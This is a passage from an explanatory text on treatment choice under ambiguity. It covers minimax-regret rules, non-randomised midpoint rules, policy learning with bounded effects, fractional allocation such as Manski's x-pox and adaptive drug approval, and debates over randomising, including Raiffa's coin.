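which is lowest at p = q. The optimal share is simply the probability that the drug is better under Nature's prior, and the formula above is that probability. With ordinary regret, the expected value would be t[q(1 − p) + (1 − q)p]. This is a straight line in p, so the Bayesian would choose 0 or 1 unless q were exactly one half.

Nature picks the a that maximises the expected square. This a is 1.23 when k is zero and falls towards zero as k grows, so the optimal share moves towards one half. The table compares the shares for an estimate of 1 with σ = 1.

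| k | Ordinary regret (sign rule or piecewise-linear rule) | Mean square regret |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.92 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

The choice of criterion matters most when k is small. When k is 1, an agency that minimises ordinary regret gives everyone the drug, while one that minimises mean square regret withholds it from 18% of patients. When k is large, partial identification dominates and the two criteria lead to nearly the same decision.

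Squaring regret also leaves only one optimal rule, because for each estimate a single treatment share minimises expected squared regret against Nature's prior. Suppose μ is zero, so that the estimate gives no information about the sign of the contrast. Under ordinary regret, an agency that gives the drug to everyone in half of all samples and to nobody in the rest does as well as one that always gives it to half the population. Under mean square regret it does worse, because its regret is sometimes zero and sometimes twice that of the agency that always treats half.

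When k is 2, the extra caution of the mean-square rule raises the largest expected regret only slightly, from the minimum of 1 to about 1.01.

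## Rules that may not randomise

Many decision-makers can't use a lottery. A benefits office usually has to treat like cases alike, and a minister who asks whether to adopt a policy wants a yes or a no. They can still choose by minimax regret, but the largest possible regret is higher than it would be with a lottery.

Suppose the contrast lies in a known interval [L, U] that contains zero. The maximum regret is U for action 0 and |L| for action 1. The decision-maker therefore takes action 1 when U exceeds |L|, that is, when the midpoint of the interval, (L + U)/2, is above zero. In the trial with missing patients, the interval runs from −7 to 13 and the midpoint is 3, so a decision-maker using this *midpoint rule* adopts the innovation.

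The largest regret is then the smaller of U and |L|. Dividing this by U|L|/(U + |L|), the lowest value that randomising can achieve, gives the price of the ban:

1 + min(U, |L|)/max(U, |L|).

In the trial this is 1 + 7/13, or about 1.54. It is never more than 2, its value when the interval is symmetric about zero.

### Why the midpoint is not a forecast

A Bayesian with a uniform prior on the interval, or any other prior whose mean is the midpoint, would make the same choice. This agreement holds only when there are two actions and regret grows in proportion to the contrast.

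Suppose the status quo cures 30 patients in every 100, and an untested drug, A, could cure anywhere from 0 to 100. The Bayesian expects 50 cures from A and adopts it. Minimax regret without randomising also selects A, because its maximum regret is 30, compared with 70 for the status quo. Now add a second untested drug, B, with the same range. The Bayesian still expects 50 cures from either drug and picks one. But the maximum regret from choosing A is now 100, since A might cure nobody and B everybody, and the same is true of B with the roles reversed. The maximum regret of the status quo is still 70, so it is now the minimax-regret choice, and would be even if it cured only one patient in 100.

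The agreement also fails in classification problems where each type of error causes a fixed regret. Suppose an applicant's index lies between −0.01 and 5, a missed applicant causes a regret of 9 and a wasted interview causes a regret of 10. An employer who follows minimax regret and may not randomise rejects the applicant. A Bayesian with a uniform prior on the index would be almost certain that the applicant deserves an interview.

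### Choosing a policy from a limited set

*Policy learning* means using data to choose a rule that assigns treatments by personal characteristics, such as age or income. The rule often has to be simple enough to explain to the public, so researchers look for the best one in a limited set, such as all rules with a single income cut-off. D'Adamo (2021) worked out how to do this when the data only narrow the average treatment effect for each type of person to an interval, in *Orthogonal Policy Learning Under Ambiguity*.

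D’Adamo considers only policies that either treat everyone of a given type or treat none of them. The derivation assumes that any combination of effects across types is possible, as long as each effect is in its own interval. Each type then has a score, which is the amount by which treating that type reduces its largest regret:

- U if the whole interval is above zero,
- L if the whole interval is below zero,
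- U + L if the interval contains zero.

The minimax-regret policy maximises the total score of the people it treats. If every policy is allowed, it treats each type whose score is positive, which is the midpoint rule. Leonid Hurwicz's criterion ranks actions by a weighted average of their best and worst results, and it selects the same policy when the two weights are equal.

When the set of policies is limited, following the scores and following the midpoints can lead to different choices. Suppose a programme must treat two equally large groups alike. The effect is known to be 5 in one group and between −14 and 6 in the other. The midpoints are 5 and −4, which sum to 1, so a planner who adds them up treats both groups. The scores are 5 and −8, which sum to −3, so the minimax-regret planner treats neither. Treating both has a maximum regret of 14, all from the second group, while treating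 neither has a maximum regret of 11, with 5 from the first group and 6 from the second.

Compared with adding up midpoints, the criterion gives more weight to the group whose effect has an unknown sign. That group counts for twice its midpoint, while the group with a known effect counts for that effect alone. D'Adamo nonetheless describes the criterion as giving priority to people whose effect has a known sign, and it does ignore anyone whose interval is symmetric about zero.

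The result also depends on which policies the oracle can choose. Here the oracle can treat the first group without the second, although the planner can't. If the oracle also had to treat both groups alike, the largest regret from treating both would be 9 instead of 14, and the planner would treat both. D'Adamo uses the less restricted oracle because it makes the calculation much easier. The restricted oracle seems a fairer standard when law or practicality prevents the planner from choosing the other policies.

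A planner can also measure regret against an existing policy. D'Adamo reports that Nathan Kallus and Angela Zhou did this in 2018 for planners who do not want to depart from current practice without good reason. If the existing policy treats nobody and the set of policies is unrestricted, the planner treats only types whose whole interval is above zero, as under maximin.

### Who should be sent on a training course

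D'Adamo applied the method to the National Job Training Partnership Act Study, in which researchers offered job training to randomly chosen applicants in the United States. Of the 6,133 people offered training, 2,118 did not take part, and 43 of the 3,090 without an offer got training anyway. The experiment therefore identifies the effect of an offer, but not the effect of training on everyone. The second effect matters to a government that could make training compulsory, for example as a condition of unemployment benefit.

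The outcome was earnings over the next 30 months, minus the training's $1,216 cost. D'Adamo assumed that the unknown average earnings were between $0 and $59,640, and let the policy depend on years of education and the previous year's earnings. For comparison, a second analysis assumed that the effect on people who followed their assignment also applied to everyone else with the same education and earnings. The table gives the share of applicants who would receive training under each analysis.

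| Policies allowed | Minimax regret | Same effect for everyone alike |
|---|---|---|
| One cut-off for education and one for earnings | 96% | 64% |
| A cut-off for a weighted sum of the two | 96% | 69% |
| The same, with squared and cubed education | 96% | 75% |

In the first row, both policies train people with less than 15 years of education. The minimax-regret policy includes those who had earned nothing, while the other policy excludes people who had earned less than $200. The two policies treat 32% of applicants differently because so many had little or no income. Maximin would train nobody, because the estimated lower bound was negative for every type.

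The 96% figure depends heavily on the earnings cap. The midpoint rule in effect assumes that people who would turn down an offer of training would earn $29,820 on average if trained, which is half the cap. D'Adamo set the cap at the 97.5th percentile of earnings and calls it a mild restriction. The cap is mild as an upper limit on average earnings, but half the cap is a questionable guess at what these people would earn. Raising the cap to the highest recorded earnings, $155,760, would raise the midpoint for the average effect by about $16,000, with no change in the experiment. Anyone who uses the midpoint rule with capped outcomes should therefore report the result for several caps.

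The estimated policy also improves slowly with more data if many types have a bound close to zero. The formula for a type's score changes when one of its bounds crosses zero, so a small error in estimating a bound near zero can lead to the wrong formula being used. If no bound is close to zero, halving the guaranteed limit on the excess regret from estimation takes roughly four times as much data. It takes about eight times as much if the bounds are spread smoothly around zero, and can take about sixteen times as much if neither condition holds.

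### When the question is who benefits

The same midpoint appears when a planner cares about how many people a treatment helps. Zhang, Luo and He (2026), in *Orthogonal Policy Learning with Ordinal Outcomes*, study outcomes that researchers can rank but not measure, such as health rated from "poor" to "excellent". They separate people who would do better with the treatment than without it from everyone else.

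Even a perfect randomised trial generally can't show how many people benefit from a treatment, because nobody is observed both with and without it. If 60% of patients recover with a drug and 50% recover without it, at least 10% must benefit and at most 50% can, since the other 50% would recover anyway.

Zhang and colleagues assign a gain to treating someone who benefits and a loss to treating someone who does not. If the share who benefit were known, treatment would be worthwhile when it exceeded

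C = loss / (gain + loss).

When the probability that treatment helps is known only to be in an interval, the maximum regret from not treating is proportional to the distance from C, the break-even probability, to the top of the interval. The maximum regret from treating is proportional to the distance from C to the bottom. A planner who may not randomise should therefore treat when the midpoint is above C. In the example the midpoint is 0.3, so the planner should use the drug if the loss is less than three-sevenths of the gain.

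This criterion groups people who would be equally well either way with people the treatment harms. That is reasonable if the main loss is the expense or inconvenience of treatment, but not if the planner is worried about serious side effects.

Zhang and colleagues compared four ways of estimating the rule in simulations with 500 to 5,000 people and three, five or eight outcome levels. The rule could be any decision tree with at most two successive splits. Correcting for errors in the underlying statistical models reduced regret substantially over much of the range they tested. Smoothing the kinks in the formula made little difference. When the models were very accurate and there were 5,000 people, the uncorrected methods did slightly better because their results varied less.

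They also applied the method to December 2021 survey data on 8,319 employed Americans with retirement accounts. The "treatment" was having an account through one's main employer, and the outcome was self-reported health on a five-level scale. The estimated policy assigned such an account to about 80% of people at C = 0.25 and about 50% at C = 0.30. This increase in C corresponds to the planner's loss rising from 33% to 43% of the gain. Nearly everyone gets the account when C is well below this range and almost nobody does when it is well above, so C affects the assignment more than a person's characteristics do.

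These figures illustrate the method and are not a reason to change pension policy. The analysis assumes that, after adjusting for factors such as age, income and education, people with and without employer accounts are otherwise comparable. People in better health may well get jobs with better benefits, and the adjustment could easily miss that.

Zhang and colleagues note that randomising might reduce regret for people whose best treatment is in doubt. It would reduce regret most for people whose midpoint is close to C. These are also the people whose assignment changes when the planner revises C slightly.

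### Averaging over sampling error

The midpoint rule requires an interval, but in practice researchers can only estimate it. In a 2023 version of their paper, Christensen and colleagues knew of no minimax-regret rule for estimated bounds when randomising is not allowed, even for a single treatment with a yes-or-no outcome. They therefore replaced part of the criterion with an average.

Their method uses the same score as D'Adamo's. The researcher draws many plausible values for the quantities that the data identify, either from a Bayesian posterior distribution or by *bootstrapping* (resampling the data). Each draw gives an interval and therefore a score, and the researcher recommends treatment if the average score is at least zero. The Bayesian version needs a prior only for the identified quantities, and in large samples the choice of prior stops mattering.

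With one normally distributed estimate and a known margin of k on either side, this method follows the sign of the estimate. When several studies bound the same effect, its decision can differ from the one reached by plugging in the estimates. Christensen and colleagues used 14 trials of job-training programmes to ask whether Germany should have offered such a programme to young men in 2010. They assumed a limit on how much the effect in Germany differed from the effect in each trial, based on how different the two populations were.

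A trial in the United States gave the highest lower limit for the effect, −0.319, and one in Brazil gave the next highest, −0.330. The gap is small compared with the average standard error of 0.034, so the Brazilian limit is higher in many draws, and the average of the higher limit is above −0.319. It would be about −0.305 if both trials had the average standard error. This increase was enough for the averaging rule to adopt the programme, which the plug-in rule rejected. For young women both rules adopted it, because the limits from different trials were further apart.

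Christensen and colleagues prove that their rule is optimal in large samples and that a plug-in rule that behaves differently is not. The proof depends on judging rules by their equally weighted average performance over true values close to one another. For any fixed set of true effects, the highest estimated lower limit already tends to be too high, and averaging adds to this error, so a policymaker who wants protection at every set of true effects has less reason to accept the correction. The method's main advantage is that it works in complicated problems, including ones with more than two options, such as choosing among several prices when the seller knows only a range for demand at the new prices.

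### Following the sign of a weighted sum

In *Evidence Aggregation for Treatment Choice* (2021), Ishihara and Kitagawa consider only rules that adopt a policy when a weighted sum of the estimates from other places is positive. They look for the weights that minimise maximum regret, still taking the maximum over all possible states of the world.

In the earlier example with two countries, where the effect can change by up to 2.5 for each unit of difference, the best rule of this kind uses only country 1. Its largest expected regret is about 12.5, compared with 9.4 for the best randomised rule. If country 1 were the only source of evidence and its standard error fell from 3.9 to 1, the largest expected regret would rise to about 16.4.

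As with the sign rule for a single study, more precise evidence makes the guarantee worse because it makes the policymaker's choice more predictable. A policymaker who can't randomise can therefore benefit from noise in the data.

### Using the data as a coin

Noise that has nothing to do with the policy is just as useful. Suppose an agency should adopt a drug with probability one half but may not toss a coin. It could adopt the drug if the number of patients who recovered in the trial is even. In a trial with hundreds of patients, even and odd totals are almost equally likely unless the recovery rate is extremely close to 0 or 1, so an even total is practically no evidence of how good the drug is.

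Montiel Olea and colleagues call a rule non-randomised if it recommends either full adoption or none for practically every possible result. The even-number rule qualifies, since anyone with the same data would reach the same decision. Replacing a lottery with an irrelevant detail of the data in this way is called *purification*. It works for other probabilities too. To adopt a drug with probability 0.79, an agency could look at the seventh and eighth decimal places of a continuous estimate and adopt if they form a number below 79.

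The agency can imitate the Φ rule as closely as it likes by varying this cut-off with the estimate. A ban on randomising, with no other restriction, therefore hardly raises the lowest achievable regret. The ban may even make the decision less trustworthy, because observers can watch a public draw, whereas an analyst could change the eighth decimal place by switching software.

Purification is harder when the irrelevant detail belongs to the people being treated. Suppose the effect lies between −1 and 3, and a planner treats everyone whose income ends in two digits below 75. If the average effect is the same whatever the digits, the largest regret is 0.75, the same as from treating a random 75% of people. But under D'Adamo's assumption that effects can differ freely between types, the effect could be −1 for everyone the planner treats and 3 for everyone else. The largest regret is then 0.75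 × 1 + 0.25 × 3 = 1.5, compared with 1 from treating everybody. The planner therefore has to assume that the digits are unrelated to the average effect, whereas a random draw makes the two groups alike on average.

A ban on randomising matters only if the permitted rules must also be simple. One natural requirement is that a better estimate should never change the decision from adopt to reject. The even-number rule violates this, since it could adopt a drug after 480 recoveries and reject it after 481. With one estimate and a symmetric margin of k, the sign rule is the best non-randomised rule that meets the requirement. When k is ten times the standard error, its largest expected regret is 59% above the lowest possible.

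## Treating different fractions of a population differently

A planner who can randomise must also choose between making one draw for the whole population and making a separate draw for each person. In the trial with missing patients, the innovation could yield anything from 7 fewer to 13 more recoveries per 100 than the status quo, and the minimax-regret probability of adopting it was 0.65. The table shows how each method would affect a million patients if the innovation yields 7 fewer recoveries per 100.

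| | One draw for everybody | A draw for each person |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who get the innovation | 1,000,000 with probability 0.65, otherwise none | About 650,000 |
| Recoveries lost | 70,000 with probability 0.65, otherwise none | About 45,500 |
| Average loss | 45,500 | 45,500 |

Each patient has a 65% chance of getting the innovation either way, and the average loss is the same. But with a separate draw for each patient, the number who get the innovation would rarely differ from 650,000 by more than 1,000, so the loss would rarely differ from 45,500 recoveries by more than 70. If the innovation is as effective as it could be, the planner again loses about 45,500 recoveries, because about 350,000 patients miss a 13-point improvement.

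Manski likewise distinguishes a fractional rule, which fixes the share of people who get each treatment, from a randomised strategy in the decision theorist's sense, which makes the shares themselves random. The distinction depends on having many people to treat. With ten patients, the number who get the innovation varies a good deal between sets of draws, and with one patient the two methods are identical.

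### X-pox

Manski uses an invented disease, x-pox, to illustrate the case for splitting a population between treatments. Everyone in a community has caught it and will die without treatment. One of two available treatments cures everyone who takes it and the other cures no one, but researchers don't know which is which. Taking both is fatal, and there is no time for a trial.

If the health agency gives everyone the same treatment, everyone lives or everyone dies. If it gives each treatment to half the community, half survive, whichever treatment works. The equal split minimises maximum regret, which is 50% of the community instead of 100%. Tossing one coin for everybody would also give each person a 50% chance of survival, but the whole community could die. Only the community can spread the risk, because each patient takes just one treatment. Even so, Manski accepts that one could reasonably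 argue for giving everyone the same treatment and hoping for the best.

Manski argues for splitting mainly because it limits the size of the error, much as an investor limits losses by holding both stocks and bonds. The comparison is imperfect because an investor receives the average return on the whole portfolio, whereas half the x-pox patients get no benefit from the effective treatment given to the other half. In *Embracing uncertainty from economic policy to space colonization* (2025), an interview published by Northwestern University, Manski said that, as far as he knew, nobody else had pushed the idea of diversification in public policy.

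The other argument for splitting is that it produces evidence. Suppose x-pox arrives in two waves. If the agency splits the first wave equally, half of those patients survive, and the agency learns which treatment to give everyone in the second wave.

In this example, the agency could learn without splitting the population. If it gave treatment A to the whole first wave and everyone died, it would know that B works. Learning is a stronger reason to split when the results of one treatment give no information about the other. For instance, a planner who keeps everyone on the status quo never finds out how good the innovation is. In *Status Quo Deference and Policy Choice under Ambiguity*, Manski counts this as a drawback of institutions that favour existing policies.

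### When a low average is especially bad

A planner who minds a drop from a low survival rate more than an equal drop from a high one has a *concave* welfare function, which rises more slowly as the average outcome improves. With a logarithmic function, for example, an increase from 10% to 20% adds as much welfare as one from 40% to 80%.

When welfare is concave, splitting the population between treatments is better than making one random draw for everybody. Splitting produces an average outcome between the two extremes, while a single draw produces one extreme or the other. Because welfare is concave, the intermediate outcome gives higher expected welfare than a gamble with the same mean, so splitting is better in every state where the treatments differ. In x-pox the difference is infinite, because a single draw could leave no survivors and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity.

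Concave welfare can also lead a Bayesian to split a population between treatments. Manski supposes that researchers agree on a probability of 0.7 that treatment B is the one that works. A Bayesian who maximises the expected survival rate gives B to everyone, accepting a 30% chance that nobody survives. A Bayesian who maximises the expected logarithm of the survival rate gives B to 70% of people and A to the other 30%. The survival rate is then either 70% or 30%, so somebody always survives, but the expected rate falls from 70% to 58%. People choosing for themselves would not produce this split, since B gives each of them the better chance.

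The logarithm matters much less when the stakes are moderate. In the trial with missing patients, Manski's formula for two possible states implies that a Bayesian with logarithmic welfare splits the population only if the probability of the innovation's best case is between 0.35 and about 0.43. The Bayesian assigns everyone to the status quo below that range and to the innovation above it.

A minimax-regret planner splits the population with or without a concave function, but a concave function usually lowers the innovation's share when the status quo's payoff is known. In Manski's school district example, using the logarithm reduces the new curriculum's share from 32.5% to 24.5%. Manski would probably use a concave function for x-pox, but is unsure which one.

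With a concave function, sampling error alone can be a reason to split the population. Suppose an experiment tests the innovation on a random sample, every outcome is a success or failure, and none is missing. With linear welfare, the minimax-regret rule can split the population only at one threshold number of successes. Manski reports work with Aleksey Tetenov showing that a sufficiently curved function leads to splits at other numbers of successes too. If the innovation's success rate could be arbitrarily close to zero, the rule may never give the innovation to everybody, even if every outcome in the sample is a success.

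### Revising the share each year

A planner who treats a new group of people, or cohort, each year can revise the split as results come in. Under *adaptive minimax regret*, the planner applies the usual formula to each cohort, using the interval known at the time.

In Manski's example, a version of the school district's problem, the new curriculum adds a preparatory programme in the summer before high school. Pupils under the existing curriculum complete 2.7 grades on average in four years. The district does not know that 90% of pupils in the programme will complete a grade in their first year of high school, 80% in their second, and 70% in each of the last two, for an average of 3.1 grades.

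At first the district knows only that the average is between 0 and 4. After a year it has seen the 90% figure, which contributes 0.9 grades. The remaining three years could add 0 to 3 more, so the interval becomes 0.9 to 3.9. The share assigned to the programme is then (3.9 − 2.7)/(3.9 − 0.9) = 0.4.

| Year | Possible average with the programme | Share in the programme | Largest regret per pupil | Average grades completed by the cohort |
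|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 4 | 0.325 | 0.88 | 2.83 |
| 1 | 0.9 to 3.9 | 0.4 | 0.72 | 2.86 |
| 2 | 1.7 to 3.7 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 2.90 |
| 3 | 2.4 to 3.4 | 0.7 | 0.21 | 2.98 |
| 4 | 3.1 | 1 | 0 | 3.10 |

The adaptive rule raises the averages of the first four cohorts by a total of 0.77 grades compared with running a very small trial for four years and then adopting the programme. But if the programme were harmful, with completion rates 10 points below the existing ones each year instead of 10 points above, the shares would be 0.325, 0.33, 0.30, 0.10 and 0, and the averages of the first four cohorts would fall by a total of 0.42 grades. A small trial would have avoided nearly all of that loss.

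*Adaptive Partial Drug Approval* (Manski 2007) points out that even a small fraction of a large population is a large experiment. In a large district, the value of learning therefore doesn't justify putting a third of all pupils in the programme. The argument about limiting errors has to justify that share. In a small population, the best split for current patients may produce too little evidence to guide the treatment of future ones. Manski left open how to balance treating current patients well against learning for future patients when identification is also a problem.

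Good early results don't always raise the share of patients given a new treatment. *Adaptive Minimax-Regret Treatment Choice, With Application To Drug Approval* (Manski, 2007) gives an example in which patients with a life-threatening disease live for an average of 3.5 of the next five years under the status quo. A new drug halves first-year deaths, from 20% to 10%, yet its share falls from 0.30 to 0.28. The formula compares the drug's possible five-year averages with 3.5 and doesn't use the status quo's first-year death rate. The planner can't rule out that every surviving patient will die in the second year. Without an assumption linking early survival to later survival, the share rises to only 0.50 by the third year, then to 0.98 in the fourth and 1 in the fifth.

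The rule can also be slow to drop a poor innovation. Another of Manski's examples is a $5,000 treatment for a chronic disease, with benefits that appear over 20 years. If society values a year in good health at $10,000, the treatment's cost exceeds its benefit by $2,100 per patient. The rule still assigns it to more than half of each of the first 16 cohorts and drops it only in year 18. If a healthy year is worth $20,000, the treatment is worthwhile and everyone gets it from year 12.

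Adaptive minimax regret minimises the maximum regret for each cohort separately, and never raises it for one cohort to benefit later ones. It therefore may not minimise the maximum regret over all cohorts together. According to Manski, which rule would do so is an open question.

Splitting can also provide evidence about options that trials leave out. Trials of cancer drugs often compare no drug with the highest tolerable dose. Manski assumes that a higher dose never makes a drug less effective and never reduces its side effects, which bounds the results of an untested middle dose. Suppose patients' average health score is 50 without the drug, 60 at the maximum dose, and somewhere between 45 and 75 at half that dose. A health agency using minimax regret would give the half dose to (75 − 60)/(75 − 45), or 50%, of patients and the maximum dose to the rest, while a doctor with only one patient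 has to choose a single dose.

### Partial approval of new drugs

Manski proposed applying the adaptive rule to drug approval in the United States. In Manski's 2007 account, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) makes a yes-or-no decision after a final Phase 3 trial, which usually lasts about three years. That is often too short to observe the outcomes that matter, so researchers use *surrogate outcomes*, such as cholesterol levels in place of heart attacks. A larger trial of the same length would only measure the surrogate more precisely.

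Under the proposal, Phase 3 trials would last long enough to measure the outcomes of real interest. Meanwhile, the manufacturer would receive a renewable licence to sell a limited quantity of the drug. At each renewal, expert advisers would set bounds on the drug's effect, and the FDA would use the minimax-regret formula to set the limit. When the trial ended, the FDA would lift the limit or ban further sales.

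| | Ordinary trial | Full adaptive rule | Partial approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets the drug before the final decision | Some of the volunteers, at most a few thousand people | A share of all patients | Some of the volunteers, plus buyers up to a limit |
| How they are chosen | At random | At random | At random in the trial, by the market outside it |
| What researchers measure | Often a surrogate outcome | The outcome of interest | The outcome of interest |
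| How the planner decides | Hypothesis test | Minimax-regret share, revised regularly | Minimax-regret limit on sales, then yes or no |

Manski calls partial approval a pragmatic compromise. Patients and firms tend to oppose longer trials because these delay access and revenue, and limited sales would provide some of both. But price, insurance and doctors' decisions would determine which patients outside the trial got the drug. If the buyers were healthier or richer than other patients, their results would be a poor guide to how well the drug works. Patients would also not have equal chances of getting it, which weakens one of Manski's replies to the charge of unfairness.

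Health systems that assign treatments themselves, such as Britain's National Health Service, could come closer to applying the full rule. They could use it for approved drugs without any change in the FDA's process.

If the evidence never shows whether a drug is better than the existing treatment, for example because too many patients leave the trial, the formula would keep the limit in place permanently. Manski finds this sensible in principle but doubts that firms and patients would accept it. The proposal also does not address how partial approval would affect which drugs firms choose to develop.

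Others have suggested alternatives to a single yes-or-no decision. *Adaptive licensing* (2012) describes approval in steps, with repeated rounds of data collection and review. Xu, Lopomo and colleagues, in *Conditional and Lenient Drug Approvals*, note that regulators often let firms sell a drug on preliminary evidence while further tests continue. They study a regulator who doesn't know how much testing costs each firm, and find that the best policy may include partial conditional approval for drugs with low expected efficacy. Their regulator maximises an expected payoff, so the case for partial approval doesn't depend entirely on minimax regret.

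### Equal chances and equal treatment

The main ethical objection to splitting is that people in the same situation should receive the same treatment. Manski reports that nobody minds when an investor or a firm diversifies, but that proposals to diversify the treatment of people have been controversial. The objection doesn't depend on the results, so someone could accept that splitting limits maximum regret and still think it wrong to treat identical patients differently.

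Manski replies by distinguishing equality before the draw (*ex ante*) from equality after it (*ex post*). If an agency splits x-pox patients by lot, they all have the same chance of getting each treatment, but they end up with different treatments and outcomes. If it gives everyone treatment A, they are also equal afterwards, though they may all die.

Manski acknowledges that democracies ordinarily expect equality after the draw. Americans with the same income, deductions and exemptions owe the same federal income tax. The US Constitution's guarantee of equal protection requires everyone in a jurisdiction to live under the same laws, and an equal chance of living under different laws would not satisfy it. But governments also use lotteries that provide only equal chances. Manski's examples include the draft during the Vietnam War, Green Cards, jury service, random tax audits and drug tests.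 Clinical trials also assign similar patients to different treatments by lot.

Most of these examples only weakly support splitting a population under ambiguity. Manski partly concedes this when he notes that governments did not adopt the lotteries to cope with ambiguity. An army that needs only some of the eligible men has to select them somehow, and a country that issues a fixed number of Green Cards can't give one to every applicant. But a health agency could usually give every patient the same drug.

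Clinical trials are a closer comparison. Medical ethics allows them only under *equipoise*, when existing knowledge doesn't show which treatment is better, and Manski treats this as essentially the same as ambiguity. But trial participants have usually volunteered, whereas the full adaptive rule would assign every patient by lot. Manski mentions that the FDA had approved some studies randomising critically ill patients without their consent, though requiring this throughout health care would go much further.

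Manski also cites American federalism, which lets states try different policies and learn from each other. This is a precedent for unequal treatment, but residents of different states don't have equal chances of living under each policy.

A planner can count unequal treatment as a loss of welfare. One version, in CeMMAP's lectures, subtracts a fixed penalty whenever the planner splits the population. With a known interval, splitting is worthwhile only if this penalty is less than the reduction in the largest regret. In the trial with missing patients, splitting reduces the largest regret from 7 to 4.55 recoveries per 100. A planner who would give up more than 2.45 recoveries per 100 to treat everyone alike should therefore give everyone the innovation.

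Using one random draw to choose a single treatment for everybody treats people equally both before and after the draw, but it risks a very bad result for the whole population.

Manski also suggests a political argument for splitting, which is that a legislature divided between two policies may find it easier to agree on a fraction than to choose one policy. To use minimax regret, its members need to agree only on which states are possible, whereas a joint Bayesian decision would require them to agree on probabilities. They could still argue about the ends of the interval, because those determine the fraction.

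### When people affect one another

The calculations for splitting a population between treatments assume that each person's outcome depends only on their own treatment. Under this assumption, treating half the population gives an average outcome halfway between the averages from treating everybody and treating nobody.

Manski gives carbon emissions as a case where dividing a population between policies fails. A government could impose strict limits on some firms and lenient ones on others, but all of them share the same climate. If lenient limits turn out to be a mistake, the damage also affects the firms under strict limits. Comparing the two groups might show what the limits cost firms, but not what strict limits for everyone would do to the climate.

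Vaccination can cause a similar problem. Suppose a vaccine works only by stopping an infection from spreading, and an epidemic costs an average of 10 per person unless at least 70% are vaccinated. Each vaccination costs 1. Vaccinating everyone prevents the epidemic at a cost of 1 per person. Vaccinating half doesn't prevent it, so the total cost is 10.5 per person, compared with 10 for vaccinating nobody. Comparing the vaccinated and unvaccinated halves would also mislead the planner, because the infection would affect both equally and the vaccine would look useless.

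The model of tuberculosis care in CeMMAP's lectures avoids this problem by assuming that treating a patient doesn't affect transmission. This makes the analysis much simpler, but it leaves out one of the main reasons for treating an infectious disease.

Manski also recommended diversification during the pandemic, in *Adaptive diversification of COVID-19 policy*. Because COVID-19 spreads so easily, groups under different policies would need to have little contact with each other, so a planner might have to assign policies to whole regions. The average result is much less predictable with ten regions than with a million people, and differences in age or in the timing of outbreaks could easily distort the comparison between policies.

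A single random draw for the whole population still works when people affect one another, because everyone gets the same policy. The minimax-regret probability is unchanged, but the planner loses the protection of a nearly certain average outcome.

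## Is randomising a reasonable response to ambiguity?

When one random draw decides for a whole population, randomising reduces the largest regret only on average. In the earlier example, where the welfare contrast lies between −1 and 3, picking action 1 with probability 0.75 limits expected regret to 0.75, but regret could be as high as 3 if the draw selects action 0.

### After the coin has landed

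A decision-maker who applies minimax regret again after the draw will want to draw again. The largest possible regret is now 1 if the draw picked action 1, and 3 if it picked action 0. In either case, a second draw would bring the largest expected regret back to 0.75. The same reasoning applies after every draw, so the decision-maker never acts. *Randomization advice and ambiguity aversion* (Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang, 2023) describes this problem for people who dislike betting on unknown odds.

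One reply is that the draw reveals nothing about the contrast, so it gives no reason to abandon a plan that was best beforehand. Critics can answer that the plan was best only as an average over both results of the draw, and that one of those results can no longer happen. The two sides disagree about whether a result that did not occur should still count. Someone who maximises expected payoff under a single prior doesn't have to settle this, because a plan that is best before the draw is still best after it.

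Redrawing can also defeat the purpose of randomising. A decision-maker who redraws once after action 0, but never after action 1, ends up with action 1 about 94% of the time, which makes the largest expected regret 0.94. With unlimited redraws it rises to 1, the same as for always picking action 1. In this example, being able to commit to the first result reduces the largest expected regret from 1 to 0.75.

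Some writers who take ambiguity seriously acknowledge this weakness. Nehring (2016) concedes that the difficulties of explaining how people who dislike ambiguity can choose rationally over time "can be disconcerting". A planner who splits a large population largely avoids these difficulties, but they remain when the decision concerns one patient or a policy that must apply to everyone.

Randomising also helps only if the true state doesn't depend on the result of the draw. In the game against Nature, Nature knows the decision-maker's probabilities but not which action the draw will pick. Aradillas Fernández, Montiel Olea and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Bayes Treatment Choice with Partial Identification*, point out that if Nature could wait for the result, there would be no reason to randomise. Nature would respond to action 1 with a contrast of −1 and to action 0 with a contrast of 3. Picking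 action 1 with probability 0.75 would then give an expected regret of 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 3 = 1.5, while always picking it would give a regret of 1.

Randomising may not help when the uncertainty comes from an opponent who can see the result of the draw before acting. For example, a guard who draws lots to choose which of two doors to protect gains nothing if the burglar can see which door is guarded. Most treatment choices don't have this problem, because a coin toss can't change how well a drug works.

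### Raiffa's coin

In 1961 the decision theorist Howard Raiffa used a coin to argue against preferring known odds. Ellsberg had described two urns of balls, one with equal numbers of two colours and the other with the same colours in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on the first urn, whichever colour would win.

Kuzmics and colleagues use a version in which the known urn has 49 white balls and 51 red ones. The other urn has 100 balls, each green or yellow. A person can bet on white, green or yellow, and wins a prize if a ball of that colour comes out of its urn. White is not the best bet under any single prior, because either green or yellow must have a probability of at least 50%.

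Raiffa suggested tossing a fair coin and betting on green if it lands heads and yellow if it lands tails. The table gives the chance of winning.

| Bet | If the ball from the unknown urn is green | If it is yellow |
|---|---|---|
| White | 49% | 49% |
| Green | 100% | 0% |
| Yellow | 0% | 100% |
| Let the coin choose green or yellow | 50% | 50% |

Tossing a coin to choose between green and yellow gives a better chance of winning than white, whichever ball comes out. Maximin and minimax regret both select the coin if it is available and white if it is not. Maximin can favour randomising here because green and yellow lose in opposite states, whereas in the treatment problem the status quo has a known payoff and is already the safest choice.

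Raiffa wanted to persuade people that preferring the known urn was a mistake. But a person can accept the arithmetic and still dislike unknown odds, and for that person tossing the coin is the best way to avoid them.

The timing problem arises here too. Saito (2011), in *Preference for Randomization and Ambiguity Aversion*, notes that Raiffa compares the bets for each colour of ball. One could instead compare them for each side of the coin. If the coin lands before the ball is drawn, the person still faces a bet on green or yellow with unknown odds. If it lands after the draw, the colour is settled and only the coin's known odds remain. Economists had usually assumed that people do not care about this order.

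Saito's model lets people differ. It values a coin toss as a weighted average of two quantities, with weight δ (delta) on the first and 1 − δ on the second:

- the lowest expected payoff, assessed before the coin lands,
- the average of the lowest expected payoffs that remain after it lands.

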